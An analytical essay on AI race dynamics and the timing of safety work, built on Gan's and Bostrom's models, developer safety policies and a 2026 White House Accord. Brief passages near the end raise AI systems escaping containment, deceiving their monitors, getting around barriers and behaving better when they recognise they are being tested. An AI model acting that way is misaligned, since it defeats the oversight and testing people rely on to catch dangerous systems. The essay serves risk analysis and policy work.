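The first factor is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would leave all of them with nothing. T is the month in which the developer completes takeoff, and r is 0.0025, so each month of waiting reduces the developer's payoff by 0.25 percent. B is the company's value even if a rival wins the race. Π is the extra value of winning, which Gan sets at three times B, and p is the chance of winning, which depends only on how far ahead or behind the developer is. A developer with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

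Suppose all three developers spend half of their computing power on capability research. If one slows down enough to finish a month later, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by about 0.0275, which raises that developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. But the delay itself lowers the payoff by 0.25 percent, and the developer's chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which lowers the payoff by another 2.5 percent. These effects cancel out, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

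If all three developers finish a month later, the cumulative hazard falls by about 0.083 and nobody's chance of winning changes. They lose only the 0.25 percent for waiting, so they gain far more from the delay than they lose.

In general, racing developers slow down only if a month's delay by all of them would lower the cumulative hazard by more than

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could gain. With three developers, this threshold is 0.083. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer, the threshold is r, or 0.0025. Gan chooses the common rule that is best for the developers, without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else.

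| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
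| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule seems to come from the prize, since risk falls from 75 to 12 percent once speed no longer helps a company win. But risk also falls to 33 percent if the prize stays and each developer takes full account of the danger its own research adds. The two causes reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the difference comes from each.

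### Why the longer period is the safer one

Takeoff lasts almost four times as long under the common rule as when developers race, but by Gan's equations the hazard rate peaks at about 0.012 a month instead of 1.20. If the risky period is the time when the hazard rate is above 0.05 a month, it lasts about five months when developers race and doesn't occur under the common rule.

The extra time comes mostly at the beginning. Developers take about 44 months to cover the first tenth of the capability scale, and in that time safety research reduces the danger of every later model by a factor of more than 32. The rule therefore works much like a long early pause and depends on the same assumptions: the weakest models are fairly safe, safety knowledge still applies to the last model, and the danger ends with takeoff.

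If safety research achieved nothing, even developers under a common rule would go as fast as they could. But if research is a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the common rule still keeps the risk to 7 percent, compared with 89 percent under racing.

Gan chose a value for how strongly a head start improves a company's chances, rather than measuring it. He picked the value that makes three developers race at the speed the AI Futures Project assumed. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to help to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that a head start helps that much.

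Gan finds no value that reproduces the assumed race if full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger, or if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. Racing can still be much more dangerous than following the common rule in those cases. With a nine-month takeoff and the original contest, for example, racing leads to a 77 percent risk, compared with about 10 percent under the common rule. If the full-speed risk is only 10 percent, a month's delay still lowers the cumulative hazard, but by so little that three developers would race even without a prize.

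The 69-month figure also leaves out foreign rivals. If they could catch up in about a year, the table's row for at most 12 months' delay applies, and the risk is 47 percent. In that case, most of the benefit depends on an agreement that also covers other countries.

### When developers spend safety gains on speed

Competition can also reduce the value of safety research. Modeling Cooperation, which builds models of AI competition, explains how in an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In this model, a company can improve its system's performance by accepting more risk. A safety insight makes any given level of performance less risky, but the company may respond by pursuing higher performance, which economists call risk compensation. For example, drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster, though seatbelts still save lives.

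Suppose a company's AI system has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a new training method would halve it. If the company keeps performance the same, the risk falls to 2 percent. If it uses the method to build a stronger system with a 3 percent risk, it loses half the safety benefit. If its rivals do the same, and each keeps increasing performance to stay ahead until the risk is back at 4 percent, competition has cancelled the whole safety benefit. In rare cases the risk could end up higher than before, but Modeling Cooperation considers the necessary assumptions very restrictive.

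A safety insight always lowers risk if companies are already at the limit of what they can build at a reasonable cost, because they can't use it to gain performance. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies are careless, since careless companies are more likely to be at that limit. More careful companies have held back some performance, and a small improvement may tempt them to stop holding back. Only a very large improvement is certain to make them safer. The limit may not last in AI, because research keeps moving it, and a safety insight could itself lead to stronger systems.

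In Gan's model, competition cancels only part of the benefit of more safety research. If every developer raised the share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent and kept capability research at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent by his equations. But safer systems make speed less dangerous, so racing developers raise capability research to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk then falls only to 54 percent, so about a quarter of the reduction is lost. With the same share for safety research under a common rule, the risk is 4 percent.

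### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some AI developers' safety policies allow them to become less careful in response to a less careful rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that developers had published by October 2025. At least six of the thirteen developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they considered how much risk their models added to what competitors' models already posed.

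OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to make any adjustment publicly, to remain more protective than the other developer, and to adjust only if the overall risk of severe harm didn't rise meaningfully. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause in October 2024. Microsoft's and Amazon's policies referred more vaguely to what other available models or tools could already do.

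For deliberate misuse, the reasoning behind such clauses is plausible. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, guarding a second one may not stop many of them. The reasoning is less convincing for misaligned systems, because each poorly guarded system is another one that could escape. Suppose a model adds 0.01 a month to the cumulative hazard with weak safeguards and 0.002 with strong ones. Two companies, one with weak safeguards and one with strong, together add 0.012 a month. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to match the first, the total rises to 0.02.

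Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can apply these clauses accurately. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, but companies struggle to assess even their own models and often keep safeguards secret. Small increases in risk can also compound. If five companies in turn each accept a risk 10 percent higher than the last, the fifth accepts 61 percent more than the starting level. A single company could also trigger a sudden decline in safeguards if several others relaxed theirs in response at the same time.

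### Restraint by one developer or by all

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves a bit more than a quarter of what the same restraint by all three would:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows down | Risk if all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the risk starts at 75 percent. The restrained developer almost eliminates its own third of the danger, which by itself would lower the risk to about 61 percent. Its rivals also slow down somewhat because the prize is large in this scenario, and the risk falls to 57 percent. With a smaller prize, they might speed up instead.

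A voluntary agreement to slow down would be hard to keep. Suppose all three developers agree to the 69-month pace, but one secretly goes back to racing and finishes in 18 months. By Gan's equations, the cheater's chance of winning rises from 33 to 96 percent. Its expected payoff rises by about 40 percent, even though the probability of a catastrophe that would ruin it too rises from 6 to 39 percent. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating and respond before the cheater gets far ahead.

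*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call from AI industry employees for tools to pace AI research internationally, notes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

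When Anthropic postponed its next model in November, Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks late would lower a developer's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33 to about 31 percent. This loss is modest but grows with each further delay. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose on all developers would avoid it, unlike the one Anthropic adopted for itself, because rivals would have to wait as well.

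Gan also describes a way to end the race without limiting speed. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would probably withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. Publishing findings differs from releasing a model's weights, which would give everyone the dangerous system itself.

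### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised in the one-page document to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

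The agreement doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from being first. The audits could lower risk by leading companies to do more safety work. But even if every developer spent five times as much of its computing power on safety research, the risk in his model would fall only to the 54 percent described above. He doesn't model how well the audits would work. If they caught dangerous systems before anyone used them, the agreement could lower peak risk without changing the pace of development.

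CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The report mentions no limit on speed.

The companies' promise to meet regularly and set safety standards may be the part of the agreement most relevant to the race. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the Center for AI Safety thinks the meetings could be the most important part of the Accord if they effectively give companies permission to coordinate. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to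 restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. The center also reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A law that set the pace for everyone would give companies a firmer legal basis for slowing down, since they would be following a rule instead of making a private deal.

### The case for competition

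Under Gan's formula, a single developer without rivals would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. That result alone favors monopoly, but the formula omits what one company, or the government that controls it, might do with sole possession of the most powerful technology in the world. Competing developers can check each other's claims, and customers can leave one that behaves badly. A common rule on speed would keep these benefits better than merging all the developers would, though the officials who enforce it would gain considerable power too.

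Competition can also reward safety. Williams and colleagues note that a company with a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and talented staff, and may have more influence over future regulation. Revenue from successful products can also pay for safety research. Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in that practice.

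Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence also pushes others to race. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race. He also thinks Anthropic could spread good practices from second place. This seems right for practices that spread through hiring, since a company doesn't need the best model to attract good researchers. It is less clear for practices that customers pay for, because many customers want the best model.

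A careful company may also want to lead so that a careless one doesn't. Gan's model can't test this argument because all its developers are equally dangerous at the same speed. Suppose that only the winner's system is dangerous, with a cumulative hazard of 0.2 if the careful company wins and 0.8 if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the probability of catastrophe is 37 percent. By racing harder, the careful company could raise its chance of winning to 70 percent. If this raised its own system's hazard to 0.25, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 32 percent, but if it raised the hazard to 0.4, the probability would rise to 40 percent.

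## Which interventions matter most before, during and after the peak?

Before serious risk begins, finding good research directions and training people probably matter most. As risk rises, safety research should come first, with constraints that give it time to work. At the peak, people most need ways to contain the systems they already have. Once the hazard rate is falling, spreading protections and keeping dangerous systems away from careless users may matter more than further research at the frontier.

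This order is hard to follow because nobody can tell at the time where they are on the risk curve. A funder might believe risk has just begun to rise when the peak is only a year away.

### Before serious risk

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) that the best time to do work depends on the kind of work. Long before a danger arrives, people understand it poorly, so research on specific problems may address systems that nobody ends up building. But a field is easiest to steer while it is small, and early recruits can train others. Early work is therefore good for setting directions and growing the field, while work on specific problems can be better targeted later.

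Suppose a year of technical research ten years before the peak is worth a quarter as much as a year close to it. A researcher could instead spend the early year training two people who each contribute one extra year of research near the peak. That would achieve eight times as much as doing the research early.

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argues against leaving all the direct work for later, because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, only the people already working on it can help, but if it arrives late, many others will have joined them, so one more person will make less difference.

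Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the peak comes in three years, when 200 people are working on the problem, and an 80 percent chance that it comes in fifteen years, when 5,000 are. If the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working, then an extra researcher preparing for the early peak is worth about six times as much as one preparing for the late peak, even though the early peak is only a quarter as likely.

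Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether early scenarios always deserve this priority. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is how much good a given effort would do in one of these worlds, regardless of how likely that world is.

Forethought accepts that fewer people are preparing for 2027 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be higher then. But later dates leave more time for money, skills and understanding to grow. The effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that rate would leave it with two to six times its current resources.

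Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to leave a few people with most of the power. If the figure is 50 percent, lowering takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world does as much good as lowering it by 1 point in the 2035 world.

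Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the scenario where automation comes in 2027, because they may well achieve enough more there to justify it. Funders probably have more leverage if automation comes later, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. The choice also depends on how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 2 percentage points if automation comes in 2027 and by 1 point if it comes in 2035, and the future is 40 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario. Focusing on 2027 is better if the two dates are equally likely, but focusing on 2035 is better if 2035 is twice as likely as 2027.

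The estimates of how valuable different futures would be are very speculative. The advice about timing is easier to accept, because some projects clearly take years to produce results. Forethought's examples include outreach to students and building up AI safety research in China.

The best reason not to put growth first is that the early stage may already be over. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 might finish in 2031. If AI automates AI research in 2028, the money for that doctorate would have been better spent on detailed plans that use existing techniques. Forethought considers such plans especially valuable if timelines are short.

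Strict constraints make less sense this early. Bostrom warns that people may conclude a premature pause was pointless and then be less willing to pause when it would help. But governments can use these years to train inspectors and develop ways to verify an agreement, and manufacturers can start making the protective equipment that takes longest to stockpile.

### The climb: an early pause or a late one?

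While risk is rising, there is a strong case for prioritizing safety research, because its results can protect every later model. Constraints can give researchers more time, but a regulator who can impose only one long pause before rivals catch up has to decide when to use it.

Gan compares twelve-month pauses that start at different times. In each, the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, then continues along the path it would otherwise have followed. An early pause protects more of that path. A later one may produce more useful research, because the developer has better models to study and work with and the findings have less time to become outdated.

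The cumulative hazard saved by a pause that starts at time t is

$$\int_t^T \lambda(u)\left[1-e^{-z(u)}\right]du \;-\; w\,g$$

The integral is the danger that the pause removes after it ends, where λ(u) is the hazard rate without the pause, T is the end of the takeoff period, and z(u) is the part of the extra safety knowledge that still applies at time u. The last term is the danger during the pause, where w is the state risk when the pause starts and g is the length of the pause, shortened to allow for the danger falling as researchers learn.

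Suppose a pause could start early or late, with a hazard of 0.3 between the two dates and another 1.0 after the later one. An early pause that halves all later hazard removes 0.65. If waiting adds 0.02, the net reduction is 0.63. A late pause can't reduce the first 0.3, and waiting with a more dangerous model adds 0.10. Even if the later research removes 70 percent of the remaining hazard, the net reduction is only 0.60. The late pause would have to remove more than 73 percent to do better, which takes nearly twice as much new knowledge as halving the hazard.

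Gan's results for the takeoff scenario are similar. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause.

| Assumptions about safety research | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts in month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples, knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant productivity, half the knowledge fades | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
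| Productivity triples, half the knowledge fades | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the best time to start is while capability is still fairly low. Under Gan's equations, the most capable model in month 9.2 is only 18 percent of the way up the capability scale, and in the main scenario just 6 percent of the danger comes before then.

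If the regulator has also promised a ceiling on risk, the pause has to start before the hazard rate passes that ceiling. At full speed, the hazard rate passes Gan's ceiling in month 13.1. A pause in month 14 could still lower total risk, but the developer would already have broken the ceiling. Starting early isn't enough by itself, because a twelve-month pause at the very beginning lowers the peak hazard rate from 1.20 to about 0.13 a month, still well above the ceiling of 0.0492.

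The case for an early pause would be weaker if research became far more than three times as productive once the dangerous system existed. A regulator who had used up the available delay on weaker models would have none left when delay was most useful. Bostrom's argument for a late pause depends on such a jump in productivity.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk, though it could give the patient many healthy years. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

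In Bostrom's basic model, people have a 2.5 percent yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, and a successful launch cuts it to about 0.07 percent. The launch may also kill everyone, but the probability of this falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research progresses.

By Bostrom's equations, life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

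Here m₀ and m₁ are the ordinary yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers the launch risk. If the risk is already below this level, launching immediately is best in the model. The table combines Bostrom's results for the best delay with the launch levels calculated from this formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
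|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting loses more life expectancy through ordinary deaths than it gains through a safer launch, so it is best to launch immediately. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 1 percent, which takes less than two years. Long waits are best at rates in between, where research lowers the risk fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but takes years to do so.

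With progress of 10 percent a year, the model's recommended launch still carries a 19 percent chance that everyone dies.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model separates the years before the system exists from a possible pause between building it and deploying it. During the first phase, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess what the final one will be like. Once they have the final system, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities for safety research.

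In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause. The rate then drops to 25 percent for a year, to 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and finally to 2 percent. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, and at 5 percent a year, by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five.

A short pause therefore achieves most of what a long one would. If the system exists today and the middle rate is 5 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent. Later years of life also count for less in these results.

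Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The first half is more controversial. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and research during that time would lower its risk by 5 percent a year from an initial 50 percent. If people could skip those ten years, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years.

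Under his assumptions, the shortcut raises the risk at launch from about 16 percent to 26 percent. It is still worthwhile in the model because about 22 percent of people alive today would otherwise die of ordinary causes during the ten years.

### Whose interests count?

Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive, and it includes their deaths from ordinary causes, which the risk curve leaves out. A death from cancer adds nothing to the area under the curve, but it is a reason to hurry in his model. A delay can therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe and still lower the life expectancy of people alive today.

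The best length of pause depends heavily on the ordinary death rate. Suppose new medicine cut that rate to the level Bostrom expects after superintelligence. For the system with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future half as steeply. The best pause is also shorter for someone who is old or seriously ill than for a healthy teenager.

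In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures the well-being of living people instead of asking what they want. He expects that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

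A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks such preferences roughly cancel out. His argument doesn't cover a wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit, an author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the related criticism that the analysis ignores existing people's wishes for their children and for humanity to survive.

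Another commenter argued that the choice of ethical view largely decides the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a single view, and that this one could be part of a more complete position. He added that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. The commenter pointed out that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction.

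The calculation shows how much people alive today would lose from a longer wait, which a policy based only on the risk curve would leave out. But the critics are right that the calculation can't determine when humanity should launch superintelligence, and Bostrom says that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

### What changes if future generations count?

If future generations count fully, the main aim is to reach a long future at all, and ordinary deaths hardly affect when to launch. The cost of waiting is then mostly the chance that something else destroys humanity first, as in Binder's deployment problem. If this chance is b a year and a successful launch removes it, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

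$$p^* = \frac{b}{b+r}$$

If the risk from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent, instead of 19 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait grows from 9 years to 38. With progress of 1 percent a year, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 170 years. The moral disagreement matters much less when progress is fast. At 90 percent a year, the wait grows only from 1.7 years to 3.1.

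These figures assume that people can delay the system's launch for as long as they choose, which is doubtful over decades. Bostrom left this perspective for later work, but he notes that his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

Counting future generations weakens the argument for rushing to develop the capability. In the ten-year example, skipping the first phase adds about 10 percentage points of risk at launch and avoids only about 1 point of risk from other causes. The argument for pausing after the system exists but before deployment still holds, because researchers learn quickly during that pause.

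Even counting future generations, it can be rational to deploy AGI before the risk reaches zero. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger gambles, so whoever decides when to deploy may accept more risk than humanity should.

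### The peak: containing the systems that exist

A late pause helps only if people can safely keep a dangerous system while they study it. Bostrom's multiphase model leaves out any catastrophe the system might cause before deployment, but unreleased systems can do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

We can use the same numbers to work out how safe the system would have to be during the pause. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when deployed. The first 3.6 months of research lower this to about 35 percent, and the following year to 26 percent. If we consider only the danger from the system itself, the first 3.6 months are worthwhile if the hazard rate from keeping the system is below about 7 percent a month, and the following year is worthwhile if it is below about 1 percent a month. A developer with poor containment should therefore pause for a few months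 at most, unless it can switch the system off or improve the containment.

This is a good reason to prioritize containment at the peak, through isolation, monitoring and reliable shutdown. These measures lower the hazard rate as soon as they work, whereas new research may come too late. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard rate during only the last three months would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Halving it during only the first fifteen months would lower the probability to 70 percent.

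But containment may fail when people need it most. A system far more capable than its monitors could deceive them or get around the barriers. Developers also can't train staff and build trustworthy monitoring during an emergency, so they have to prepare while risk is still rising, even though most of the benefit comes at the peak.

Constraints can add a short delay. Bostrom thinks a leading developer can slow down on its own with relatively few side effects, by using its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. A lead of several months could cover the first 3.6 months of rapid learning, but probably not the following year. A pause long enough to cover that year too would require the main developers to agree to stop together, perhaps with inspectors to check that their largest data centres are idle.

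The pause can vary in length. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time safety work has lowered the risk by another 20 percent. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk still has an 80 percent chance of passing.

In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both count as improvements in the model because testing lets developers launch sooner when the evidence is good and wait longer when it is bad. Testing helps only if decision-makers respond to the results and the system doesn't behave better because it recognises the tests.

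### The descent: protecting everyone else

In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends with takeoff, so risk doesn't decline gradually after the peak. If the hazard rate does fall gradually, most of the remaining danger may come from outside the leading companies. Some developers may not use the safe methods, and others may run old models that anyone can copy.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a month, and the leading developers account for a fifth of it. Frontier research that halves the risk from those developers would lower the total hazard rate by 10 percent. Spreading known safety methods and defences would lower it by 40 percent if this halved the risk from everyone else. A better training method for the next frontier model also doesn't fix copies of an older one that people have already downloaded.

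Defences and limits on access work well together after the peak. Suppose the number of groups that can run a dangerous system doubles every year, while better defences reduce the danger from each group by 40 percent a year. The total danger still grows by 20 percent a year. If limits on access slow the growth in the number of groups to 50 percent a year, the total danger falls by 10 percent a year.

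Such limits could include keeping the weights of dangerous models secret and controlling who can rent enough computing power to run them. They mainly lengthen the adaptation buffer. Bostrom describes an extreme case where a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. He also warns that enforcing a lasting prohibition could push society toward totalitarianism. Narrow limits on the most dangerous systems would probably need less surveillance than a general ban.

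Spreading safety methods can also backfire. According to Binder's paper, doing so may not always reduce existential risk, because a selfish actor may be willing to take a gamble that is bad for humanity. For example, a group might refuse to launch a system with a 60 percent chance of killing everyone but launch it once a safety technique lowers the chance to 20 percent. Defences that protect the rest of the world create less of this temptation, since they don't make the system safer for the group that launches it.

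The best reason to keep frontier safety research the first priority is that the risk could climb again. If developers are still making much more capable systems, moving most researchers to older problems would be dangerous. Spreading protections should take priority only when frontier AI is under control or advancing slowly.

### Height and length at each stage

The table shows the likely effects of new work at each stage. During the descent, height refers to any later peak.

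| Stage | Safety knowledge | Defences | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before serious risk | Height: lower if the work still applies. Length: shorter if safe methods arrive sooner. | Height: lower if general defences are ready in time. Length: slightly shorter. | Height: lower only if people use the time. Length: little change, but a later start. |
| Climb | Height: much lower if the knowledge carries over. Length: shorter if it leads to reliably safe methods. | Height: lower if containment is ready before the peak. Length: little change. | Height: lower if people learn during the delay. Length: usually longer. |
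| Peak | Height: little change unless research is very fast. Length: shorter. | Height: lower as soon as containment works. Length: little change. | Height: lower if the rules cover existing systems. Length: longer by up to the delay. |
| Descent | Height: lower if a new climb begins. Length: shorter if everyone adopts the methods. | Height: lower as protections spread. Length: shorter if they outpace the threat. | Height: lower while access limits hold. Length: shorter if defences catch up in that time. |
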